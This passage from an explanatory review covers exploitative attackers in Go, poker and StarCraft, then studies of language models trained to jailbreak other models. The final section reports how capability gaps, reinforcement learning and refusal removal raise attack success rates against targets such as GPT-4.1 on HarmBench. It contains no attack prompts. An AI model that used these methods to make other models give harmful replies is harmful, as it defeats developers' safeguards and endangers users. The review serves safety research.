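The real attacker's rating depends just as much on its opponents. It won 3.5 percent of its games against ELF OpenGo, which it had never trained against. A player who scored 3.5 percent against a human world number one rated 3,828 would be rated about 3,250 and rank among the world's top 250 players. But ELF is stronger than the top human, and if its rating is 4,395, the attacker's is about 3,820, close to the best human's. The attacker's games against KataGo give it a rating above 5,100, but a novice beats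 it comfortably.

The KGS rank is the best of these measures of general competence because it comes from thousands of games against many different opponents. The other figures each come from a single engine, and engines share the weakness that the attacker exploits.

### Separating skill from circularity

Balduzzi and colleagues show how to split any table of results into a transitive part, which ratings can express, and a cyclic part, which they can't. They convert every win rate into a rating difference with the Elo formula, then average each player's rating advantage across the whole pool, counting the player's advantage over itself as zero. The differences between these averages form the transitive part, and subtracting them from the converted table leaves the cyclic part.

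Suppose, for illustration, that KataGo's advantage over the novice is 2,000 points and the novice's over the attacker is 200. The attacker's measured advantage over KataGo is 623. The averages are then 459 for KataGo, 141 for the attacker and −600 for the novice.

| Pair | Advantage | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo over novice | 2,000 | 1,059 | 941 |
| Novice over attacker | 200 | −741 | 941 |
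| Attacker over KataGo | 623 | −318 | 941 |

The transitive part alone gets two of the three pairs wrong. It ranks the attacker below the KataGo it beats and above the novice it loses to.

The split can produce a cyclic part even when no players beat each other in a circle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are mostly transitive but not additive: the players can be put in a consistent order, but the gaps between them don't add up. If A is 200 points better than B, and B is 200 better than C, then A should be 400 better than C. If A is only 300 better, the split produces a cyclic part even though A beats both. The Go result is a stronger failure, because no order of the three players fits.

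Balduzzi and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier circular result among Go programs, involving two reduced versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. The version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat the version with a policy network, which proposes moves, in 70 percent of games. The policy version beat Zen in every game, but Zen beat the value version in 60 percent of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings.

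In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues extend the split from a table of players to all the players a neural network could represent. They point out that in a purely transitive game, it makes no difference which opponent a program trains against, because the player that does best against one opponent also does best against all the others. If Go were purely transitive, perfecting an attack on KataGo would also have produced a great all-round player. Self-play relies on a similar assumption, that a new version that beats the last one will also beat the versions before it.

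### Do circles disappear among strong players?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that circular results become rarer as players improve. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of circularity at that level. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where different styles beat one another in circles, and narrows again toward perfect play.

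Go provably contains circles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Two players can each fill half of the board with stones in any order and still be able to win or lose afterward. Strategies can therefore use the order of these opening moves as a code to identify themselves, look up in a fixed table which of the two should win, and play the rest of the game to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies play terribly, so they belong well below the top in playing strength.

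The narrowing toward the top is a hypothesis with experimental support. Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players for each of several games by varying how deeply a search program looked ahead, and found the predicted shape. For Go, they used tiny boards such as 3 by 3. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of online chess games between humans, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

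Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against this hypothesis, which would suggest that games involving a player as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the attacker loses to novices, so it sits low on the spinning top, where the hypothesis predicts circular results. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a program trained to beat chosen opponents may be very weak, and they mention the tricks that people found against OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

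This reply fails for the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which strategies form layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. Players can lose only to others in the same layer or a higher one, so any circle must stay within a single layer. KataGo, professionals, novices and the attacker would all have to share a layer that ranges from beginners to superhuman players. Putting the attacker in a lower layer doesn't help, because KataGo would then be losing to a player in a layer below its own.

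Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games are less tidy, and they also offer a looser version based on the *Nash equilibrium*, a way of choosing at random among the available players so that no opponent has an advantage on average. The players used in this mixture form the top cluster. Removing them and repeating the calculation gives the next cluster, and so on. A higher cluster as a whole does at least as well as a lower one, but individual players in the lower cluster can still beat players in the higher one.

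This allows for a weak player that beats KataGo, but the method wouldn't necessarily class the attacker as weak. Suppose the players are KataGo, a professional, a novice and the attacker, and only who usually wins is counted. The equilibrium then gives KataGo, the professional and the attacker a probability of one third each, and the novice falls in the cluster below. The attacker is in the top cluster because it is the only one of the four that beats KataGo.

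The reply works if height means average results against a wide range of players. The attacker is then low, so its wins show that KataGo was in a circle with much weaker players despite its height, but not that strong all-round players beat one another in circles. KataGo may also be far from perfect play, where, under the hypothesis, circles should vanish. We can't infer how far from the fact that it beats every human.

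Tseng and colleagues tested more directly whether programs become harder to exploit as they get stronger, by tracking their transformer-based program and a conventional 10-block network during training. Both became more vulnerable to the original cyclic-adversary as they improved at Go. The weakness appeared early and showed no sign of fading by the end of training, though neither program got close to perfect play, so it could still fade at higher skill levels.

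### Rating methods that allow for circles

Elo is still a standard choice. Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform on which language models play games against each other, uses Elo-style ratings for chess. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that every pair of models plays 40 games, with each model playing White in half of them. This removes the distortion from uneven schedules, but circular results would still distort the ratings, and the choice of models could too. For Werewolf, an eight-player game of hidden roles, the platform instead uses a method based on game theory.

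One way to allow for circles is to store more than a single number per player. Balduzzi and colleagues' *multidimensional Elo* gives each player an ordinary rating r and, in its simplest form, two further numbers, a and b. When player 1 meets player 2, it replaces the rating difference with

r₁ − r₂ + a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

The extra terms can favor player 1 over player 2, player 2 over player 3 and player 3 over player 1. This method identified the correct favorite in all three pairings in the circle of AlphaGo versions and Zen. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (Lin and Wu, 2025) instead uses categories, somewhat like rock, paper and scissors. Its method updates each player's rating and the relationships between categories after every match.

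Other methods change how much each opponent counts. Balduzzi and colleagues' *Nash averaging* scores every player by its results against the equilibrium mixture, so adding ten copies of a novice doesn't change the scores. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend this protection against copies to games with more than two players and games that aren't zero-sum. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) computes a separate equilibrium for each context in which people compare AI systems.

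These methods remove some of Elo's distortions, but they can't produce a ranking that agrees with every result in a circle. In the group of four, Nash averaging gives KataGo, the professional and the attacker equal scores and puts the novice last, even though the novice beats the attacker. Multidimensional Elo or a system of categories can record that the attacker has an advantage over KataGo, but only once the two have played. Before 2022, no method could have found this circle in KataGo's results, because the attacker did not exist yet. As Balduzzi and colleagues noted in 2019, a player who seems worse than another in every way may belong to a circle that nobody has fully observed.

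## What makes an attacker a narrow specialist

A player can try to do well against everyone or to win as much as possible against one particular opponent. These aims call for different strategies when player A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Game theory defines exactly what the best strategy against one opponent is and how much it can gain.

### Best response and exploitability

Let u(a, b) be the average payoff of an attacker a against a victim b. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a fixed payoff v that the attacker gets on average when both sides play perfectly. Then

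best response to b = the strategy a with the highest u(a, b)

exploitability of b = the highest u(a, b) that any strategy a can reach, minus v

In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, so v is 0. The best response to a player who always throws rock is to throw paper every time. This wins every round, so the exploitability of "always rock" is 1, the maximum. But "always paper" is just as exploitable, because it loses every round to scissors. Only a player who throws each shape a third of the time, in an unpredictable order, has an exploitability of 0. That player never loses on average, but only breaks even against one who always throws rock.

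The best response is equally extreme when the victim's flaw is small. Suppose the victim throws rock 40 percent of the time and the other two 30 percent each. Paper then earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round, rock earns 0, and scissors loses 0.1. The best response is still to throw paper every time, even though this loses 1 point per round to an opponent who always throws scissors.

Nobody can compute a best response to a Go program, since Go has about 10^172 positions. But Wang and colleagues point out that any attack gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If both sides play each color equally often, perfect players would win half their games against each other. The cyclic-adversary wins 97.3 percent against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 47.3 of a possible 50 percentage points. No strategy could do much better against this victim,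 although the same attacker loses to novices.

### Why a fixed opponent is easier to beat

In the extreme case, an attacker needs no skill. Suppose a Go program always plays the same move in the same position, and somebody beats it once in a game of 200 moves. Anyone who repeats the winner's 100 moves in order will beat it again, because the program will give the same replies. That list of 100 moves is a best response to the program, however strong the program is. It is useless against anyone else, because it includes no moves to play after a different reply.

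KataGo is less predictable than this because its search and its choice of move are both partly random. The cyclic-adversary therefore had to learn to handle many variations, but it needs good answers only to what KataGo is likely to do, which is a small part of what can happen in Go.

A fixed opponent also turns the attacker's task into an ordinary single-player decision problem. When two players learn at the same time, each improvement by one changes what works for the other. If the victim stays the same, the attacker can treat its moves as part of the environment, like the roll of a die. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) makes this point about poker. Against a fixed victim, the attacker never needs to be unpredictable. A poker player whose opponents can adapt has to bluff at the right frequency, but one facing a fixed opponent can take the action with the highest expected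 winnings in each situation.

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, argue that a small network is enough for the attacker, and they measured how well one does. They used Liar's Poker, in which each player holds a hidden row of digits and players take turns bidding on how often a digit occurs in all the hands together. The bidding ends when everyone else challenges a bid. If the bid was correct, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent; otherwise, the bidder pays each of them one unit. The researchers used self-play to train a program, Solly, which held its own against elite human players in a reduced version with three digits per hand. They then stopped updating Solly and trained attackers against it.

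Solly's network has two hidden layers of 256 units, while each attacker's has three layers of 64. If both take the same 170 numbers as input, Solly has about 110,000 weights and each attacker about 19,000, excluding the output layers. Solly trained on billions of hands, and each attacker trained for one million steps. Each attacker learned to play from only one seat at the table, while Solly can play from any seat.

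In the two-player game, the attacker won about 12 units per 100 hands from the finished Solly, with a standard error of 3. In the three-player game, the attackers won about 1 unit per round from versions of Solly with very little training, but only about 0.25 from later ones. For comparison, a player who won every round as the bidder would earn 2 units per round. An attacker with hidden layers four times as large did no better, so network size did not limit the attackers.

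The study shows that a small network can beat a larger, stronger one in this game. The researchers did not train a network of the smaller size by self-play, so it is unknown whether one would have failed as an all-round player. The falling reward shows that general training left the specialists less to exploit, though they still made a profit.

### Four ways to be narrow

An attacker can be narrow because it beats only one victim, uses only one trick, succeeds only in a few kinds of position, or pursues only one goal. It can also be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another.

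The pass-adversary became more specialized as it trained. It started training against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's development and finished against the 2022 network. For much of that time, it beat both networks in more than 90 percent of games when they did not search. By the end, it still beat the 2022 network almost every time, but its win rate against the older network had fallen to about 22 percent. Developers of all-round players try to prevent this. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) replace the test opponent with the best candidate so far whenever progress levels off, because candidates tested against a fixed opponent may fit that opponent's particular flaws.

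The cyclic-adversary is narrow in its methods and seems to have no plan besides the ring. It became this narrow during training, according to a Go expert on the team who studied games from different stages. Early on, it won by capturing various groups whose liberties KataGo's early networks had misjudged, and the expert could find no consistent plan. After about 220 million of its 545 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building one huge group with few liberties, and scattering stones around it that KataGo could capture at once. From about 270 million steps on, it mostly used the ring. Even in the ten losses the expert examined, it had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing.

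The cyclic-adversary can handle few kinds of position, as its results on different board sizes show. It and the pass-adversary both trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, with about 11 percent of the games on boards smaller than 12 by 12. Against KataGo at 8,192 visits, the cyclic-adversary won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the same sizes on which it builds rings. The pass-adversary beat KataGo without search on every board size, so it is less narrow in this respect, although a ban on early passing defeats it completely.

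An attacker in Go has the same goal as any other player, to win the game, so neither program is narrow in its goal. In other settings, making the victim fail is a separate task from performing well. A language model that only tries to make another model break its rules may be good at nothing else, yet succeed against many victims and in many ways.

### Specialists in a victim and specialists in a task

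A victim specialist depends on the habits of a particular opponent. A task specialist is good at one kind of work, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses, and can do it against new opponents. Measuring transfer, meaning the attacker's success against victims it did not train on, distinguishes the two.

Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem, a poker program that is a task specialist. It trained against strong opponents, earlier versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players, and it reads the record of earlier hands against its current opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, it won about 1 big blind (a forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes) per hand from the flawed players, about twice as much as a version of an earlier program trained only by self-play. It did about as well against flawed players it had not trained against, and it stayed close to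 perfect play against strong opponents. When the team hid the earlier hands from it, its winnings fell by about half, so much of its advantage came from recognizing what its opponent was doing wrong. The evidence from Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, is less clear, because AlphaExploitem's average winnings from unfamiliar opponents hardly rose during training.

The cyclic-adversary is much closer to a victim specialist. Wang and colleagues tested it without further training against two other superhuman Go programs.

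| Victim | Did the attacker train against it? | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network | Yes | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Leela Zero | No | 40,000 | 8 of 132 (6.1%) |
| ELF OpenGo | No | 80,000 | 5 of 142 (3.5%) |

With so few wins, the true rates could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 percent against Leela Zero and 1 to 8 percent against ELF. The extra search can't explain the drop, because the attacker won 72 percent of its games against KataGo at ten million visits. But a novice would have almost no chance against either program, so part of the attack must work against them too.

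The test probably understates how much the three programs have in common. The attacker's search still predicted KataGo's replies, as it did in games with people, so the attacker may have lost some games because its predictions were wrong rather than because its opponents were more resistant to the ring.

Transfer also varies among KataGo's own networks. The cyclic-adversary does well against the network from a quarter of the way through KataGo's development, but poorly against a much earlier one. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one attacker against the 2022 network and another against the quarter-way network, then tested each attacker against both networks. Each did better against the network it had trained against, however much the victims searched, so the attacker trained against the 2022 network did better against the stronger victim. Wang and colleagues conclude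 that different KataGo networks have weaknesses of their own.

### A simple method that beats strong poker programs

In poker, researchers can measure much more exactly how much an attacker gains from knowing its victim. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested leading programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In this game, each player has two private cards, both share up to five public cards, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The programs' strategies came from solving a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes.

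The attack, called local best response, needs a form of gray-box access. It can look up how likely the victim is to take each action with each possible hand. At the start of a deal, it treats all the hands the victim could hold as equally likely. Whenever the victim acts, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the victim would act that way with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterward:

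Calling: w · pot − (1 − w) · c

Betting x more: f · pot + (1 − f) · [w′ · (pot + x) − (1 − w′) · (c + x)]

Here c is the number of chips needed to match the victim's bet, w is the attacker's chance of winning the hand, f is the chance that the victim folds, and w′ is the attacker's chance of winning against the hands the victim would not fold. If neither value is above zero for any bet size, the attacker folds. The attacker plans only one action ahead.

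The table gives the attacker's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

| What the attacker may do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Use 56 bet sizes in all four betting rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

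Each program lost more than four times as much to this attacker as it would have lost by folding every hand. Even an attacker that never bet or raised won money from all four. Yet the programs were strong when judged in the usual way, by playing each other. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship, where less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three. Slumbot had also beaten Act1 directly but lost more to the attacker, so results between strong programs were a poor guide to how exploitable they were.

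The attacker plays crude poker. It bets too much too early, so three of the four programs lost far less when the attacker could bet in every round. Lisý and Bowling also tested the attacker against a program that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only a few bet sizes. When the attacker was limited to those sizes, it lost 536 per hand, although a true best response would have won 90. When it could use other sizes, it won 2,403.

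Local best response works against any program whose probabilities it can look up, using the same few rules each time, so it is not a victim specialist. It wins because it has detailed access to the victim's strategy and that strategy has large flaws. The tests did not include the programs that later beat professionals at this game, so the figures describe only the poker programs of that time.

### What specializing costs

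Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how poker specialists, each built to beat one program, perform against other opponents. Their targets were seven programs that play limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. For each target, they typically recorded 5 million hands, estimated how often the target took each action in each type of situation, and computed a best response to that estimate in a simplified version of the game. They then played all seven resulting counter-strategies against all seven targets and against CFR5, a program close to perfect play in the simplified game.

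Every counter-strategy beat its own target, by between 33 and 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand. (Folding every hand loses 750.) But the counter-strategies lost 42 of their 49 other pairings. The results against A60, a failed experimental program, show how brittle they were. A60 lost 2,170 per hand to the counter-strategy designed to beat it, nearly three times what it would have lost by always folding. Yet it beat the other six counter-strategies, including one that had beaten a much better program.

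Even a small change in the target reduced how much a counter-strategy won. Two of the targets, S1239 and S1399, came from the same calculation and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, the counter-strategy for S1239 won 106 per hand, while the one for S1399 won 75, about 30 percent less.

Johanson and colleagues also developed a family of compromises, called restricted Nash responses. The attacker assumes that its opponent follows the estimated strategy with probability p and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the attacker. It therefore chooses the strategy a that maximizes

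p · u(a, estimate) + (1 − p) · (a's payoff against its worst opponent)

At p = 0 this gives perfect play, and at p = 1 it gives the pure best response. In between, each solution wins the most possible from the estimated opponent for the risk it takes. A strategy that won more from the estimated opponent and did at least as well against its own worst opponent would score higher on the whole expression, which is impossible because the solution already maximizes it.

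The next table compares the pure counter-strategies with compromises chosen to lose about 100 per hand in the worst case. The averages for the other opponents cover the remaining six targets and CFR5.

| Target | Pure, against its target | Pure, average against the others | Compromise, against its target | Compromise, average against the others | CFR5 against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
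| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 | 17 |

The compromises aimed at the S programs won about as much from their targets as the pure counter-strategies did, and no longer lost to most other opponents. Those aimed at A60 and A80 won just over a quarter as much from their targets as the pure counter-strategies, but still several times as much as CFR5 did. In the 49 other pairings, the compromises lost only 12, and never by more than 45 per hand.

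A team of specialists is not necessarily a good all-round player either. Johanson and colleagues combined four pure counter-strategies with a rule that chose among them based on their results during a match. The team did better on average than CFR5 against the four programs its members were made to counter, but only because it won so much from A80. It did poorly against two unfamiliar programs, whereas a team of four compromise strategies beat both by more than CFR5 did.

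*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) develops this idea for an attacker that has to learn about its opponent during play. Against one strongly flawed opponent in Leduc hold'em, a restricted response with p = 0.5 kept 46 percent of the best response's gain with only 6 percent of its exploitability. Choosing at random before each hand between perfect play and the best response gives a much worse tradeoff, because exploitability grows in direct proportion to how often the attacker plays the best response.

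Their program starts with near-perfect play and counts the opponent's actions. It treats a habit as a weakness only once the statistics clearly distinguish it from perfect play, and then computes a restricted response. Before using the new strategy, the program calculates how much the worst possible opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds a fixed limit. Misjudging the opponent can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but can't push its expected loss past the limit. Against 24 scripted opponents, the program gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waits for enough evidence to exploit the opponent fully. A coin-flip mixture based on the same statistics exceeded the limit by a factor of almost 14. The safety check requires searching the whole game, so it is feasible in small poker games but not in Go.

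The cyclic-adversary's training had no comparable budget. It did not reward the ability to beat novices, so nothing in it favored keeping skills that did not help against KataGo.

### Specialists built on purpose in StarCraft

DeepMind deliberately trained specialists for AlphaStar, a program that reached the top human league in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a training league with three main agents, meant to become strong all-round players, and nine exploiters. Three of the exploiters, called main exploiters, were victim specialists because they played only against the current main agents. The other six, called league exploiters, played against all past players in the league to find weaknesses that many of them shared.

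The main agents also trained against saved copies of the exploiters, so they could learn to fix the weaknesses the exploiters had found. DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters to an earlier network so they would look for new weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues note that resetting may quickly produce specialist strategies that other players can exploit, but that was acceptable because the exploiters did not have to be good all-round players.

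DeepMind tested the value of the exploiters in smaller experiments that used one map and one of the game's three races for both sides. The table's second measure compares how well whole leagues resist exploitation, and higher is better.

| Players in the league | Main agents' Elo rating | Resistance to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
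| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Specialists therefore made the all-round players stronger and harder to exploit. In a tournament among all the players the league had produced, later main exploiters performed worse than earlier ones, while the main agents improved steadily. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust.

*TStarBot-X* (2020), a later StarCraft project, takes a less favorable view of the same results. It reports that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents as training proceeded, and argues that the computing power would have been better used elsewhere. Its own league had one main agent with 32 GPUs for training and eight exploiters with 8 GPUs each. The exploiters kept building on their earlier training and stayed competitive with the main agent throughout the 57-day run. So a specialist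 with a quarter of the training hardware could keep up with an all-round player that was still learning, which is harder than beating a frozen one.

Even with exploiters, players in the AlphaStar league mostly fell into a clear order of strength, rather than beating each other in cycles as in rock-paper-scissors. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* (Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) compared the patterns of wins and losses in many games and grouped the league with others that have such an order.

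AlphaStar's exploiters also started with more general skill than the Go attackers, which began with random weights and learned little beyond their trick. The exploiters began as copies of a network that had learned from human games and already played better than 84 percent of ranked human players. DeepMind entered only the main agents in its games against people, so the results don't show how much of that skill the exploiters kept after they specialized.

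## Language models: general capability against training to attack

Attacking a language model, unlike beating a Go program, is different from the attacker's usual tasks. Researchers can therefore measure an attacker's general capability and attack skill separately, and can train a model to attack without making it larger.

In these experiments, one model writes messages to another, the *target*, and tries to get a reply that the target's developers trained it not to give. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of test goals, on which the attacker succeeds. Most of the test goals come from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own classifier for judging replies.

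Language models that have not been trained to attack succeed more often when they are generally more capable, and they do badly against targets more capable than themselves. But small models trained to attack outperform larger models without that training, and some succeed against targets far more capable than they are.

### The capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The 22 attackers were all open models, and the 29 targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of the attackers had been trained to attack, but the team modified them so that they would not refuse to take part, because refusals would have hidden their skill. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench goals, and a goal counted as a success if any attempt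 worked. The attackers followed four published procedures that imitate human testers, and each pair's score comes from its best procedure.

The measure of general capability was MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects ranging from physics to psychology. If the attacker answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and the target a share *t*, the *capability gap* is

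gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

Each term is a score on the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. Raising a score from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.20, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent, which halves the errors, adds 0.75. A positive gap means the attacker is the more capable of the two.

Panfilov and colleagues converted the success rates to log-odds as well and fitted a straight line for each target:

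log-odds of success = k · gap + b

The median line has a slope k of 1.73 and an intercept b of −0.79. The best attacker in the study answered about 62 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Against a target that scores 37.5 percent, the median line gives

gap = ln(0.62 / 0.38) − ln(0.375 / 0.625) = 0.49 + 0.51 = 1.00

log-odds of success = 1.73 × 1.00 − 0.79 = 0.94

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.94)) = 72%

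The same attacker does much worse against better targets.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap for an attacker scoring 62% | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | +1 | 72% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 81.6% | −1 | 7% |

An attacker as capable as its target therefore succeeds on fewer than a third of the goals, even with 25 attempts at each. To succeed on half of the goals against the target that scores 62 percent, an attacker would have to score about 72 percent itself.

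The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with benchmark scores in place of ratings and a constant that favors the target. One unit of gap corresponds to about 300 Elo points. Like Elo, the curve uses a single number for each player, so it can't represent a model that is weak in general but unusually good at attacking.

The assumption worked well for the attackers in the study. Their average success across targets rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores, with a rank correlation above 0.84. As targets became more capable, the highest success rate any attacker reached fell slowly until the target was about as capable as the best attacker, then fell quickly. A curve fitted only to targets from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, also roughly matched the results against commercial reasoning models, all of which outscored every attacker.

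Panfilov and colleagues use the median line to forecast how often human testers will succeed, assuming that the testers score 89.8 percent on MMLU-Pro. They forecast a success rate of about 11 percent against a target that scores 95 percent. But a benchmark score doesn't measure how much practice a tester has had at attacking, and the forecast depends on practice making little difference.

### Where benchmark scores fall short

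Four targets, Meta's three Llama 2 models and its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, did not fit the pattern. They resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median line and suspect that safety training explains their resistance, since the Llama 2 models are known for refusing even harmless requests and the Llama 3 model seems to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. So developers can make a model much more resistant than its general capability would suggest, and they can probably do the same for its skill at attacking.

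Better attack procedures also raised success rates for the same pairs of models, and they kept working when the target was further ahead of the attacker. Each procedure gives the attacker instructions and examples written by people, so even the untrained attackers had some expert knowledge to draw on, though they had no practice of their own.

Each attacker also graded the target's replies during the attack, and more capable models are better graders, so the correlation could have come from better grading instead of better attacks. To check, the team kept two attackers fixed and changed the grader. Success over 25 attempts hardly changed. A better grader only helped to pick the most promising attempt when only one attempt counted.

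Scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, predicted attack success better than scores on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that a good attacker needs some of the insight into people that effective persuaders have. They also point out that multiple-choice questions don't measure persuasion and that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. Models that do well on one part of the benchmark tend to do well on all of it, so all the correlations were high, and 22 attackers is a small sample for distinguishing between them.

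The most important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that MMLU-Pro is a proxy for attack skill. If somebody trained a weak model into a strong attacker, the capability gap might not capture the improvement. The researchers add that attackers trained against a particular target had often done poorly against newer ones. Results published since then are more favorable to trained attackers.

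### Training compared with size

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, as attackers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The attackers held conversations of up to five turns with GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025, which also graded the results. The training goals came from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests.

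The researchers then tested the attackers against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench goals, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge. They gave untrained copies of the same two models the same test and instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that training raised the smaller model's score by 47.5 points and the larger model's by 31, and the untrained scores are inferred from these gains.

| Success against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
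|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37% | 60% |
| Trained to attack | 84.5% | 91% |

Doubling the size of the untrained attacker added 23 points, while training the smaller one added more than twice as much. The trained 7-billion-parameter model beat the untrained model twice its size by 24.5 points. Both models come from the same family and faced the same target, goals and judge, so the table separates the effects of training and size better than a comparison of unrelated models could.

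Model size still matters after attackers are trained. Training cuts the larger model's lead in success rate from 23 points to 6.5, but much of that narrowing occurs because neither attacker can exceed 100 percent. The larger attacker failed on 37 percent fewer goals than the smaller one before training (40 percent against 63) and 42 percent fewer after it (9 percent against 15.5). When the attackers could send only one message, training widened the larger model's lead from 4 points to 10. In that test, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 29 to 69.5 percent, and the 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 33 to 79.5.

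Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested attackers that others had built. Two came from *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5 models with a related method. Others were "uncensored" models, modified to stop refusing harmful requests but not trained to attack.

| Attacker | Trained to attack? | Success against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, from Feng and colleagues | Yes | 80.5% |
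| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters, from Feng and colleagues | Yes | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters, uncensored | No | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, uncensored | No | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, uncensored | No | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o, uncensored, with an attack strategy designed by people | No | 35.5% |

GPT-4o is far more capable in general than a 3-billion-parameter model, but a model of that size trained to attack succeeded seven times as often. It still succeeded more than twice as often when GPT-4o had a human strategy to follow. The strategy tripled GPT-4o's success rate without changing GPT-4o itself, so it had lacked some knowledge of how to attack.

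GPT-4o's low score also fits poorly with the capability curve, since even the 7-billion-parameter model without attack training did better. One possible reason is that a model modified to comply with harmful requests may try to fulfil the request itself instead of getting the target to do it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe this as a common failure when training their own attackers, but they don't say whether it happened to GPT-4o.

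### Refusals and a stronger teacher

A model that hasn't been trained to attack can fail because it doesn't know how or because it refuses to try. Panfilov and colleagues dealt with refusals before their tests, but the models without attack training in the two-by-two table still had their ordinary safety training. Some of the gain from attack training could therefore come from fewer refusals.

In some models, the main obstacle was clearly unwillingness to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model, raising its single-message score on HarmBench from 0.5 to 71 percent. Before that, the model had often recognized that the task was adversarial and held back. Feng and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused throughout reinforcement learning and learned nothing until they added a preparatory stage that stopped the refusals.

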